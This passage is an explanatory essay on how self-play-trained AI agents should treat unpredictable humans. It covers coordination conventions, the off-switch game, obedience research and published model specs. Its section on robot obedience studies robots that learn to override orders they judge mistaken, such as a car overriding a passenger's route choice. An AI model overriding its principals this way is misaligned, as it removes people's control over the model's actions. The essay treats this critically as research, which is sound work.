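# How AI agents should treat humans they cannot model or coordinate with

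## Why people are strangers to agents trained with their own copies

Self-play trains an AI agent by having it interact with copies of itself. The agent plays every side of a game or task, a learning algorithm reinforces behavior that earned reward, and the improved copies play again. Self-play produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker, and it can do this without any record of human play.

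Many of the jobs that people now want agents to do involve working alongside humans rather than competing against an opponent. A self-driving car has to merge into traffic among human drivers. A coding agent may edit a file that a programmer has open. The agent has to fit its actions to those of someone it never trained with, and self-play has only given it experience with copies of itself. How should it treat a person whose next move it can't predict and with whom it has no agreement?

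### How copies settle on arbitrary rules

In a cooperative task, self-play searches for a pair of strategies, one for each side, that earns the most shared reward:

(π₁, π₂) = argmax J(π₁, π₂)

Here J is the expected reward when the two strategies play together. Many pairs of strategies often tie for the highest J, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one of them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Copies trained together soon agree on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but a second pair trained separately has probably agreed on a different one. If a player from the first pair is matched with a player from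 the second, their expected score is about 0.11. Two strangers would do far better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained by ordinary self-play would never choose it.

An arbitrary but shared rule of this sort is a convention. Driving on the left is an example, since driving on the right would work just as well if everybody did it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Self-play readily produces conventions, and some are very odd. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on a limited supply of hints, trained agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the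 partner's newest card was safe to play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, remark that no human would immediately understand this use of the hint.

Researchers expose these private codes through cross-play, in which they pair agents that were trained separately. If the agents score much lower in cross-play than in self-play, they were relying on something their new partners didn't share.

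Language models can also fail to coordinate with a new partner, even though they have read an enormous amount of human writing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5. With no agreed code, removing the wall is the sensible move because it guarantees a score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog. Each described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

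Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it perform worse. GPT-5.2 as Alice then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal was there, which gave Bob no information. Stronger models are not reliably better. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

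An agent can learn from self-play feedback without developing private codes. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write their strategies as computer programs and refine them using only self-play feedback. The resulting agents achieved the best results to date on two benchmarks of zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a new partner without practicing together first. What an agent already knows when self-play begins probably matters a good deal.

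### Why a mistake helps in a contest and hurts in a joint task

Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why self-play worked at chess if it leaves agents so ignorant of people. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right.

In the competitive tree, the person loses whatever the agent gains. The agent assumes that the person will always make the most damaging reply, so it avoids the left branch and goes right, where it expects to get 3. The person then picks the wrong reply by mistake. In the cooperative tree, both receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it assumes that the person will help it reach the best outcome, 8, but the person again picks the wrong reply.

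| | Agent expects | Agent gets after the slip | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive game | 3 | 7 | loses 7 instead of 3 |
| Cooperative game | 8 | 1 | gets 1 instead of 8 |

The agent assumed both times that the other player would play perfectly. That is the most pessimistic assumption in a contest, where any mistake by the other player helps the agent, but the most optimistic one in a joint task. The 1 in the second tree is the lowest payoff in that game, so the agent couldn't have done worse by going right.

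In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods provably converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) stress in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that there is no similar guarantee once a game involves cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. For example, an agent that learned to communicate only with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The researchers also report that DORA, an earlier program trained without human data on the strategy game Diplomacy, was superhuman in a purely competitive two-player version. In the full game, where seven players need one another's support, it did very well among its own copies but poorly with everybody else.

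### The merge game

Most encounters between agents and people mix the two cases. Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows to one lane, and each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Person goes | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes** | −100, −100 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each side would rather be the one that goes, but both care much more that exactly one of them does. The game resembles Chicken, the standard model of two drivers daring each other to swerve. In the usual version of Chicken, two players who both yield do fairly well, but here they get nothing because neither goes, which matters for polite machines.

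Copies of one agent can handle this. If they all follow the rule "the car on the left goes", the left car gets 3 and the right car gets 1 at every merge, for a total of 4. This rule is a convention, since the opposite rule would work equally well. But a person doesn't know the rule. If she is on the left and waits, the agent on the right also waits, and both get 0. If she is on the right and goes, the agent on the left also goes, and they crash.

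### Four ways to be beyond the agent's reach

"The agent can't predict this person" covers at least four situations, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest reason is that the agent has no data on the people it encounters. An agent trained through self-play has never encountered a human driver, and a company with millions of hours of city traffic data may still have none on farm vehicles on a mountain road. Hu and colleagues make this condition part of their definition of zero-shot coordination, in which the agent sees none of its partner's behavior beforehand. More computing can't make up for the missing data, so the agent needs more observation.

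An agent may also have a wrong human model, meaning a wrong prediction of what a person will do in each situation. This can be more dangerous than having no data, because a wrong model may still make confident predictions. The perfect partner assumed in Carroll's cooperative tree is a wrong human model, and so is a model fitted to too few people. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments with a cooking game, a planner that relied on an inaccurate model could get stuck and score badly. In the merge game, a crash is so bad that a small error about how often people yield is enough to make going a terrible bet.

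A correct model may still not be enough, because the two sides may lack a shared convention. Suppose the agent knows for certain that half of all drivers follow "left goes" and half follow "right goes". Its statistics are perfect, and it still has no idea what the driver beside it will do. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how heavily people rely on such unspoken rules. For every card that a Hanabi player put down, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared that with how often plays really failed. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicted. In a separate set of games, people with AI partners managed 16.4 points. For pairs of simple rule-based agents the figure was −0.6. (The human pairs came from an online community that teaches its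 conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.)

Skill at Hanabi doesn't make an agent play like a person. Fukushima and Puphal compared people with agents trained to read progressively more into a partner's past moves. The most advanced agents averaged 24.16 points out of 25, against 18.52 for the human games. Yet people were far better at using a hint about one card to convey something about another. After a color hint of that kind, human plays beat the prediction from the hint's literal meaning by 61.3 points, while the agents' plays beat it by 13.7. Telling agents the conventions does help. Chirra and colleagues gave their coding agents a written account of the conventions that human players use, and the agents then outperformed earlier methods when paired with a bot from outside their own training. This only works where someone has written the conventions down, and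 few drivers could write down the conventions they follow.

Finally, the person may change in response to the agent, so what the agent is trying to learn can shift while the agent is learning it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls this the moving target problem. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) gives a short example, with the agent's payoff listed first.

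| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the agent earns more by choosing Down. But a player who is learning will notice and settle on Left, which leaves the agent with 2. If the agent keeps playing Up instead, the other player learns to choose Right, and the agent gets 3. So how the other player behaves depends on how the agent plays. Records of past behavior can't solve this problem, because they describe people reacting to some other agent, and learning during play is slow. Powers and Shoham had to assume that the other player remembers only the last few rounds, and the exploration their guarantee requires still grows exponentially with the length of that memory.

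### What a learning agent should guarantee, and to whom

Computer scientists have tried to define what a good learner should achieve when it doesn't know who it will meet. The best-known attempt is Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). They consider a game with known payoffs, repeated many times, and set three requirements for the agent's average payoff. The agent must meet each requirement to within a small error ε, with high probability, after a reasonable number of rounds.

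- **Targeted optimality.** The designer names a class of players. Against any member of that class, the agent earns as much as the best possible response would.
- **Compatibility.** Against its own copies, the agent earns at least what it would get in its worst efficient equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone; here "efficient" means that no other equilibrium is better for one side without being worse for the other. In the merge game this comes to 1, and "the car on the left goes" satisfies it.
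- **Safety.** Against everybody else, the agent earns at least its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other party does: max over π₁ of min over π₂ of EV(π₁, π₂), where EV is the agent's expected payoff.

A person whom the agent can't model falls outside the target class and isn't a copy of the agent, so only the safety clause covers her, and that clause protects the agent. The merge game shows how little protection this gives her. An agent that always yields is guaranteed a payoff of 0. It can do slightly better by going at random with probability p, which earns 3p if the person yields and 1 − 101p if she goes. The two are equal at p = 1/104, which raises the agent's guaranteed payoff to 3/104, or about 0.03. If the person always goes, an agent following this policy drives into her about once in every 104 merges. The safety clause allows a designer who tolerates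 an error of 0.03 to choose steady yielding instead, but doesn't require it.

The omission is even clearer in Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, which opens with a strategy they named BullyMixed. This strategy picks whatever gives the agent the highest payoff, assuming the other side will give in and respond as well as it can. In the merge game, that means going every time. The algorithm falls back on its guaranteed payoff only later, if its average drops too low, and by then there may have been several crashes. Many algorithms of this family follow a pattern that DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, sum up as "propose, then adapt". They start with the move that copies would recognize and adjust if the other player turns out not to be a copy. On a road, the person shares the harm from any crashes that happen before the agent adjusts.

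Powers and Shoham did call their criteria baseline guarantees, and they were writing about matrix games rather than traffic. Later work added a fairness requirement but, oddly, only for play between copies. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, require two copies to split their gains above the security value as equally as possible, which in the merge game would mean taking turns. Against anyone else, their agent again only has to protect its own guaranteed payoff.

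The criteria therefore leave open how much accommodation, or adjustment, an agent owes a person it can't predict. Researchers and engineers have four main answers. The first is deference, where the agent gives way to whatever the person chooses. The second is to keep a safety margin of extra distance, time or reserve, so that an unexpected move does no serious harm while the agent continues its task. The third, bolder answer is influence, where the agent works out how the person will probably respond and acts on that, for example by edging forward because most drivers will brake. Influence becomes exploitation when the agent gains from the person's predictable responses at her expense. The fourth is to try to train agents that a stranger can work with from the first meeting.

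## The case for giving way

An agent that defers needs to predict very little because the person's choice determines what it does. If she goes ahead, the agent waits, and if she tells it to stop, it stops. It can do this for somebody whose habits it has never observed.

### Hidden reasons, stakes and consent

The person often knows something the agent doesn't. A driver who won't let a self-driving car merge may have seen a cyclist its cameras missed. A programmer who tells a coding agent to leave a slow function alone may know that an auditor is about to inspect it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that this problem would remain even if a robot knew exactly what a person wanted, because she might know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. An agent can't weigh a reason it doesn't know about, but that reason still counts if the agent lets the person decide.

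The human usually has more to lose as well. A crash may kill her, whereas the agent's owner loses a car and the same software goes on driving the rest of the fleet. The payoffs in the merge game leave this out, since each side loses 100 in a crash. The argument is weaker when the agent acts for someone who faces the same risk, such as a patient in a self-driving ambulance.

The person also never agreed to the agents' conventions. A human driver had no say in a rule like "the car on the left goes" and no way to find out about it, so if an agent following it drives into her, its maker can hardly blame her. Traffic law also binds people who never agreed to it, but governments publish it, drivers have to learn it before they get a license, and voters can press to have it changed, none of which is true of a convention that emerged during a training run.

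The driver never consented to the agent's private rule, so the agent shouldn't hold her to it, but that doesn't mean it should give way to her at every merge. Two human strangers with no shared rule would probably settle who goes first with a wave.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the argument from hidden reasons as a game between a person and a robot with an off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U is negative if the action would harm her. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

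Suppose the human is perfectly rational, so she allows every action that would help her and stops every action that would harm her. E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible.

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | E[U] |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose and wait | E[max(U, 0)] |

Waiting is never worse than the better of the other two choices:

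E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm. Her decision gives the robot free information about the sign of U, which can't make a sensible decision worse.

Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old files. It estimates an 80% chance that deletion would have a value of 10 to the programmer and a 20% chance that it would have a value of −20. Deleting the folder without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks first and she always answers correctly, it deletes the folder only when that helps her, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

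Waiting only helps because her answer depends on what is good for her. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, it would never expect to do better by waiting than by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the programmer gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether or not the folder matters. Asking is then worth

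8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

The first term is the benefit when she correctly allows the deletion, and the second is the harm when she mistakenly allows it. Deleting without asking is still worth 4, so asking is the worse choice if she is wrong more than a third of the time.

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let G be the action's possible benefit multiplied by its probability, and L the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Waiting pays as long as

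e < min(G, L) / (G + L)

The next table applies this to the folder, with the benefit fixed at 10.

| Chance that deleting helps | Loss if it doesn't | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a flawless person | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 20 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99% | 200 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 17% |

As the agent grows more confident, it has less reason to accept the person's mistakes. An agent with no doubt would gain nothing by asking her, and would lose if she ever erred. In the last row, the possible loss is ten times larger, so even an agent that is 99% sure should ask a person who gets one answer in seven wrong.

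A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With β close to 0 she is almost perfect, and with a very large β she might as well flip a coin. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting pays exactly when

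σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly her chance of saying yes rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot should wait if it is quite uncertain and her answers track what is good for her, but not if it is fairly sure and she would often overrule it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

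Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The right action for the car is very clear, and the toddler's judgment is very poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Designers can't solve this problem by making a robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a robot's uncertainty and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

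Too little doubt is probably the bigger danger. The error rates in the table assume that the agent's confidence is justified. An agent that is 99% sure, but would be right only 80% of the time, stops asking when the programmer's error rate reaches 2%, although it should keep asking until that rate reaches 33%. Self-play can easily make an agent overconfident in this way.

The game also assumes that she knows U when she decides. If the robot has seen something that she hasn't, she may reason perfectly and still press the switch at the wrong time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where each player may see only part of the situation.

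### When a robot should stop obeying

The robot in the off-switch game starts with some uncertainty, whose source is unexplained. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn from a person's orders what she wants. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and cost. Only she knows the weights, but both try to maximize the total.

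Milli and colleagues measured a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with always following orders. They proved that an optimal robot with a correct model never has a negative autonomy advantage. Such a robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it should disobey once it has seen enough of her choices to recognize an order as a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a learning robot obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Robots gained more in the long run with people who made more mistakes, but took longer to learn what those people wanted because their orders were less reliable evidence of it.

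This changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car can take a short, a medium or a long route, and its model of its passenger's preferences includes only distance. The short route is best if she dislikes driving, and the long one is best if she enjoys it. No preference about distance can make the medium route best. So when she orders the medium route because it passes a pharmacy, the car treats the order as a mistake and overrides her.

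The car has mistaken a hidden reason for an error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features also obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features did far less damage. They made the robot more obedient, and it still learned the right weights eventually. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

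How the robot learns also matters. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, a common method, estimates the person's preferences as those that make her orders so far most probable. If there is a cap on how extreme its estimates can get, it will follow her first order whenever any preference could justify it. It also takes the same actions even if it has misjudged how error-prone she is. The robot that is best in theory has neither property, so it may be the riskier choice when its model could be wrong.

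Milli and colleagues used the first property to build a warning system. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each of those orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that one. It almost always should have. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This check improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them when none were missing.

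"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. With strangers, that period may never end, because a driver at a merge gives one signal and is gone, so the agent never gets the ten orders it would need to test its model of her. A company could pool data from millions of merges, but if its engineers left out something drivers care about, every car in the fleet would overlook it.

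### What yielding earns in the merge game

An agent that always yields in the merge game earns 1 if the person goes and 0 if she also waits. If she goes with probability q, yielding is worth q on average. Going is worth

−100q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 103q

Going has the higher expected payoff only if q is below 3/104, or about 2.9%. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore has to be more than 97% sure that she will wait. If it gives her payoff equal weight, it has to be about 98% sure, or about 99.6% sure if her loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 100, which is closer to the truth for a person in a car. An agent that can't predict her will rarely be that sure.

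Another advantage of constant yielding is that strangers can learn it quickly. A person who knows that the agent will yield can go straight away, without learning any code. She gets 3 and the agent gets 1, for a total of 4, which is as much as two copies of the agent would get with their private rule.

An agent that always yields may wait a long time at a merge if the human driver doesn't know it will yield and politely waits too. If she does know, she gets the better outcome at every merge, and some people may learn to take advantage of that.

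The off-switch theorem can't settle how far an agent should give way to a driver in the next lane. It applies to a robot whose only goal is a person's good, so that person's decision is evidence about what the robot is trying to maximize. The driver's choice shows what suits her, but the car is working for its passenger. The case for yielding to her has to rest on what she has at stake, her lack of consent, and her better knowledge of whether she is about to go.

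### The people an agent works for and everybody else

The passenger chose the trip and can give the car instructions. Deferring to her means following them, or at least stopping when she says so. The other driver gives the car no instructions, and in some jobs the agent may even have to work against the interests of the person it is dealing with, as when it haggles with a seller for a buyer. An agent owes people like the other driver and the seller consideration, which means taking into account how its actions affect them, but not necessarily letting them decide.

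AI companies have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, although *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, explicitly distinguishes "principals" from third parties. Principals are those on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions carry weight, such as the businesses that build on Claude and their users. Third parties in a conversation are people whose interests carry weight. On that definition, a pedestrian's shout of "stop" at a car matters because her safety does and because she may have seen something, not because it is an instruction.

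Askell and colleagues want Claude to defer to users on matters within their own lives and purview. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the programmer's way. They also want Claude to be "broadly safe", a stronger requirement that it not undermine appropriate human oversight, for example when somebody with the proper authority tells it to stop an action. They say this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, but Claude should not undermine such oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning.

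In the off-switch game, a robot stops deferring when it is confident. Askell and colleagues argue for deference even then, because training is imperfect and a given version of Claude might have mistaken views or harmful values without knowing it. A faulty model's confidence is poor evidence that it is right. Milli and colleagues reached a similar view by studying robots whose models were missing features.

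OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, has a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the reason for this arrangement: if OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

The new version also limits how far a model should go in guessing what a user would want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Milli and colleagues' ideal robot does this when it infers a person's preferences and acts on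 them over her objection, whereas OpenAI wants its models only to advise. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec also requires them to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 to guide models from 2027 onward, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) in THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements establish who can stop an agent, but not how it should treat a cyclist it passes while carrying out a task.

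Such rules all assume that somebody suitable is in charge and can respond in time. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists four situations where that assumption fails: the orders go against the actual goals of the people who gave them, the human authority has been compromised, the chain of command is too slow, or nobody is sure who is in it. On roads, the most familiar problem is slowness, because a car has to decide whether to merge long before anybody could approve it.

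For people outside the chain of command, OpenAI relies mostly on limits to harm. The October 2025 *Model Spec* already included preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. In the revised version, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of those affected, and follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Following social norms might cover some of the unwritten conventions that self-play misses, if the model knows them.

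Mowshowitz describes two further changes that affect bystanders. Unless explicitly told otherwise, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a useful safeguard for an agent trained mostly in simulation, because it can't dismiss the other driver as another simulated car. But OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. Users still can't override the firm safety limits, but a bystander's other protections now depend partly on the user's instructions.

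## The case for keeping a safety margin

A car might keep a safety margin by following at a longer distance, and a coding agent might keep one by saving a copy of a file before editing it. Engineers who favor this approach want the agent to act normally while a person behaves as predicted, and to widen the margin when the person doesn't.

The merge game shows why the agent's trust in its own predictions matters so much. Going (worth 3 − 103q) beats yielding (worth q) only if q, the chance that the person goes, is below 3/104, or about 2.9%. Suppose the agent's human model puts q at 1%. Going then looks like an easy choice, worth 1.97 against 0.01. But suppose there is also a chance w that the model is wrong about this driver, and that drivers it is wrong about go half the time. The true figure is then

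q = 0.01(1 − w) + 0.5w

This exceeds 2.9% once w is above about 3.8%. So an agent that is 95% sure of its model still shouldn't go, even if the model gives a 99% chance that the driver will wait.

A margin gives the agent another option, such as approaching slowly enough to stop if she goes. The agent then earns 2 instead of 3 when she waits, because it loses some time, and −2 instead of −100 when she goes, because it has to brake hard. If she goes with probability q, the slow approach is worth 2 − 4q on average.

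| Chance that the person goes | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Go at full speed |
| 1% to 40% | Approach slowly |
| Above 40% | Yield |

The payoffs for the slow approach are invented, but any similar numbers give the same pattern. The agent should merge at full speed only when it is almost certain of its prediction. Over a wide middle range of confidence, it can still merge slowly without relying entirely on that prediction.

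### Trusting a prediction while it fits

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes how a robot can adjust its safety margin in real time. In its example, a small four-rotor drone crosses a room where a person is walking. She walks at about 1 meter per second and the drone flies at up to 0.25 meters per second, so it can't count on dodging her at the last moment.

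The drone's model is that she is heading for a known place by the shortest route. Each step u that she could take from her position x has a value Q(x, u), which is higher the less walking it leaves her overall. The model gives each step a probability proportional to exp(β × value):

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

The sum runs over every step u′ open to her. With β at 0, all steps are equally likely, and with a very large β she almost always takes the most direct one. (The β in the off-switch game ran the other way, with large values for error-prone people.)

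Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational somebody is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model fits her. A person who walks around a coffee spill is perfectly rational, but she looks erratic to a drone that doesn't know about the coffee. After each step, the drone updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief in β

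This example uses only two values of β, 3 and 0.1, each with a starting probability of 50%. A step straight toward the door has a value of 0, and a step to the left or right has a value of −1.

| | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| If β = 3 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| If β = 0.1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Drone's forecast at the start | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Drone's forecast after she steps left | 42% | 29% | 29% |

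When she steps left, the drone's belief in β = 3 becomes

(0.5 × 0.045) / (0.5 × 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.322) ≈ 0.12

One sidestep has cut its confidence from 50% to 12%, and another would cut it to 2%. A straight step at the start would have raised it from 50% to only 72%, so in this example surprising behavior lowers confidence faster than ordinary behavior raises it.

The drone has only become less confident that she will go straight, and it still gives left and right the same probability. This is useful with strangers because the drone can become careful without a better explanation of what they are doing.

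The planner then repeats the forecast step by step to get a widening set of places where she might be. It rejects any route on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1% at any moment. Suppose the shortest route passes through a spot that she would reach only by stepping left twice more. A drone certain that β = 3 would estimate the chance of a collision there at 0.2% and fly through. After the update above, the drone estimates it at about 9% and goes around.

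The real system used about ten values of β and gave old observations less weight over time so that the drone's confidence could recover. It also allowed for the furthest the drone might stray from its planned path. As a shortcut, it treated the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole route, which slightly underestimates the risk. Fisac and colleagues relied on constant replanning to make up for this.

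One study tested three simulated drones on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. One drone adapted how much it trusted its model of the person, one always trusted the model (β = 10), and one never did (β = 0.05). All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

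This is good evidence that a robot can be both safer and quicker if it can detect when its predictions may be wrong. But the walkers were recordings, so they couldn't respond to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't respond to the robot.

The same idea works with more complicated predictors. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied it to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the movements of road users. When a driver does something to which the network had assigned a low probability, their method widens the range of actions the car prepares for. They tested it on two scenes from a public driving dataset, chosen for their rare maneuvers.

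In one scene, a stationary car in the far right lane started a U-turn as the self-driving car approached at 21 meters per second, about 47 mph. The network had predicted that the other car would stay still or creep forward. With the confidence update, the self-driving car detected the danger 52 meters before the stop line and stopped smoothly. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 meters and crashed, because it needed at least 22 meters to stop. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The network had predicted that this driver would wait because the cars nearby were waiting. The self-driving car had 48 meters of warning with the update, compared with 6 without it. These are only two scenes, though, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence setting by hand to work in both.

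### When the person reacts to the robot

Other drivers react when a car merges. If a self-driving car's model assumes they won't, it will predict a crash for every plan to pull in ahead of someone, and the car may never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. To avoid it, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) added the person's reaction to the model in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*.

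They built a safety monitor, a program that watches the car's planner and takes the controls when a crash is close. Traditional monitors guard against anything the other driver could physically do. Theirs estimates both β and whether the driver is leading or following. A follower chooses her path in response to the car's, while a leader chooses hers expecting the car to adjust. The monitor ignores moves that are very unlikely given its current estimates. If she stops fitting either role, β falls, all moves become about equally likely, and the monitor goes back to guarding against anything she could physically do.

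Tian and colleagues tested this in a simulated roundabout, with drivers who reacted as the model predicted and distracted drivers who didn't react. They also removed each half of the method in turn. The override rate is the share of time the monitor was in control.

| Simulated driver | What the monitor used | Collisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts as predicted | Worst case only | 0% | 23.3 |
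| Reacts as predicted | Confidence, no reactions | 0% | 24.7 |
| Reacts as predicted | Confidence and reactions | 0% | 4.7 |
| Distracted | Worst case only | 0% | 42.1 |
| Distracted | Reactions, no confidence | 25% | 11.3 |
| Distracted | Confidence and reactions | 0% | 41.7 |

Modeling a human driver's reactions let the car continue its trip, and tracking its confidence in that model kept it from hitting a driver who wasn't paying attention. With the distracted driver, the full method correctly behaved almost exactly like the worst-case monitor.

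Tian and colleagues also ran the monitor on 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. It raised far fewer alarms than the worst-case version, but the drivers still often broke its limits without crashing. People evidently accept smaller margins from each other than even this monitor requires.

### Rejecting a model altogether

Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule shows which of the agent's candidate models fits best, but all of them may be wrong. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes how an agent with the wrong set of models can get stuck in an endless cycle, always believing that it is taking the right actions to finish its task. Including a model in which the human might do anything, such as one with a very low β, gives some protection. The agent can also test a model without comparing it to a rival.

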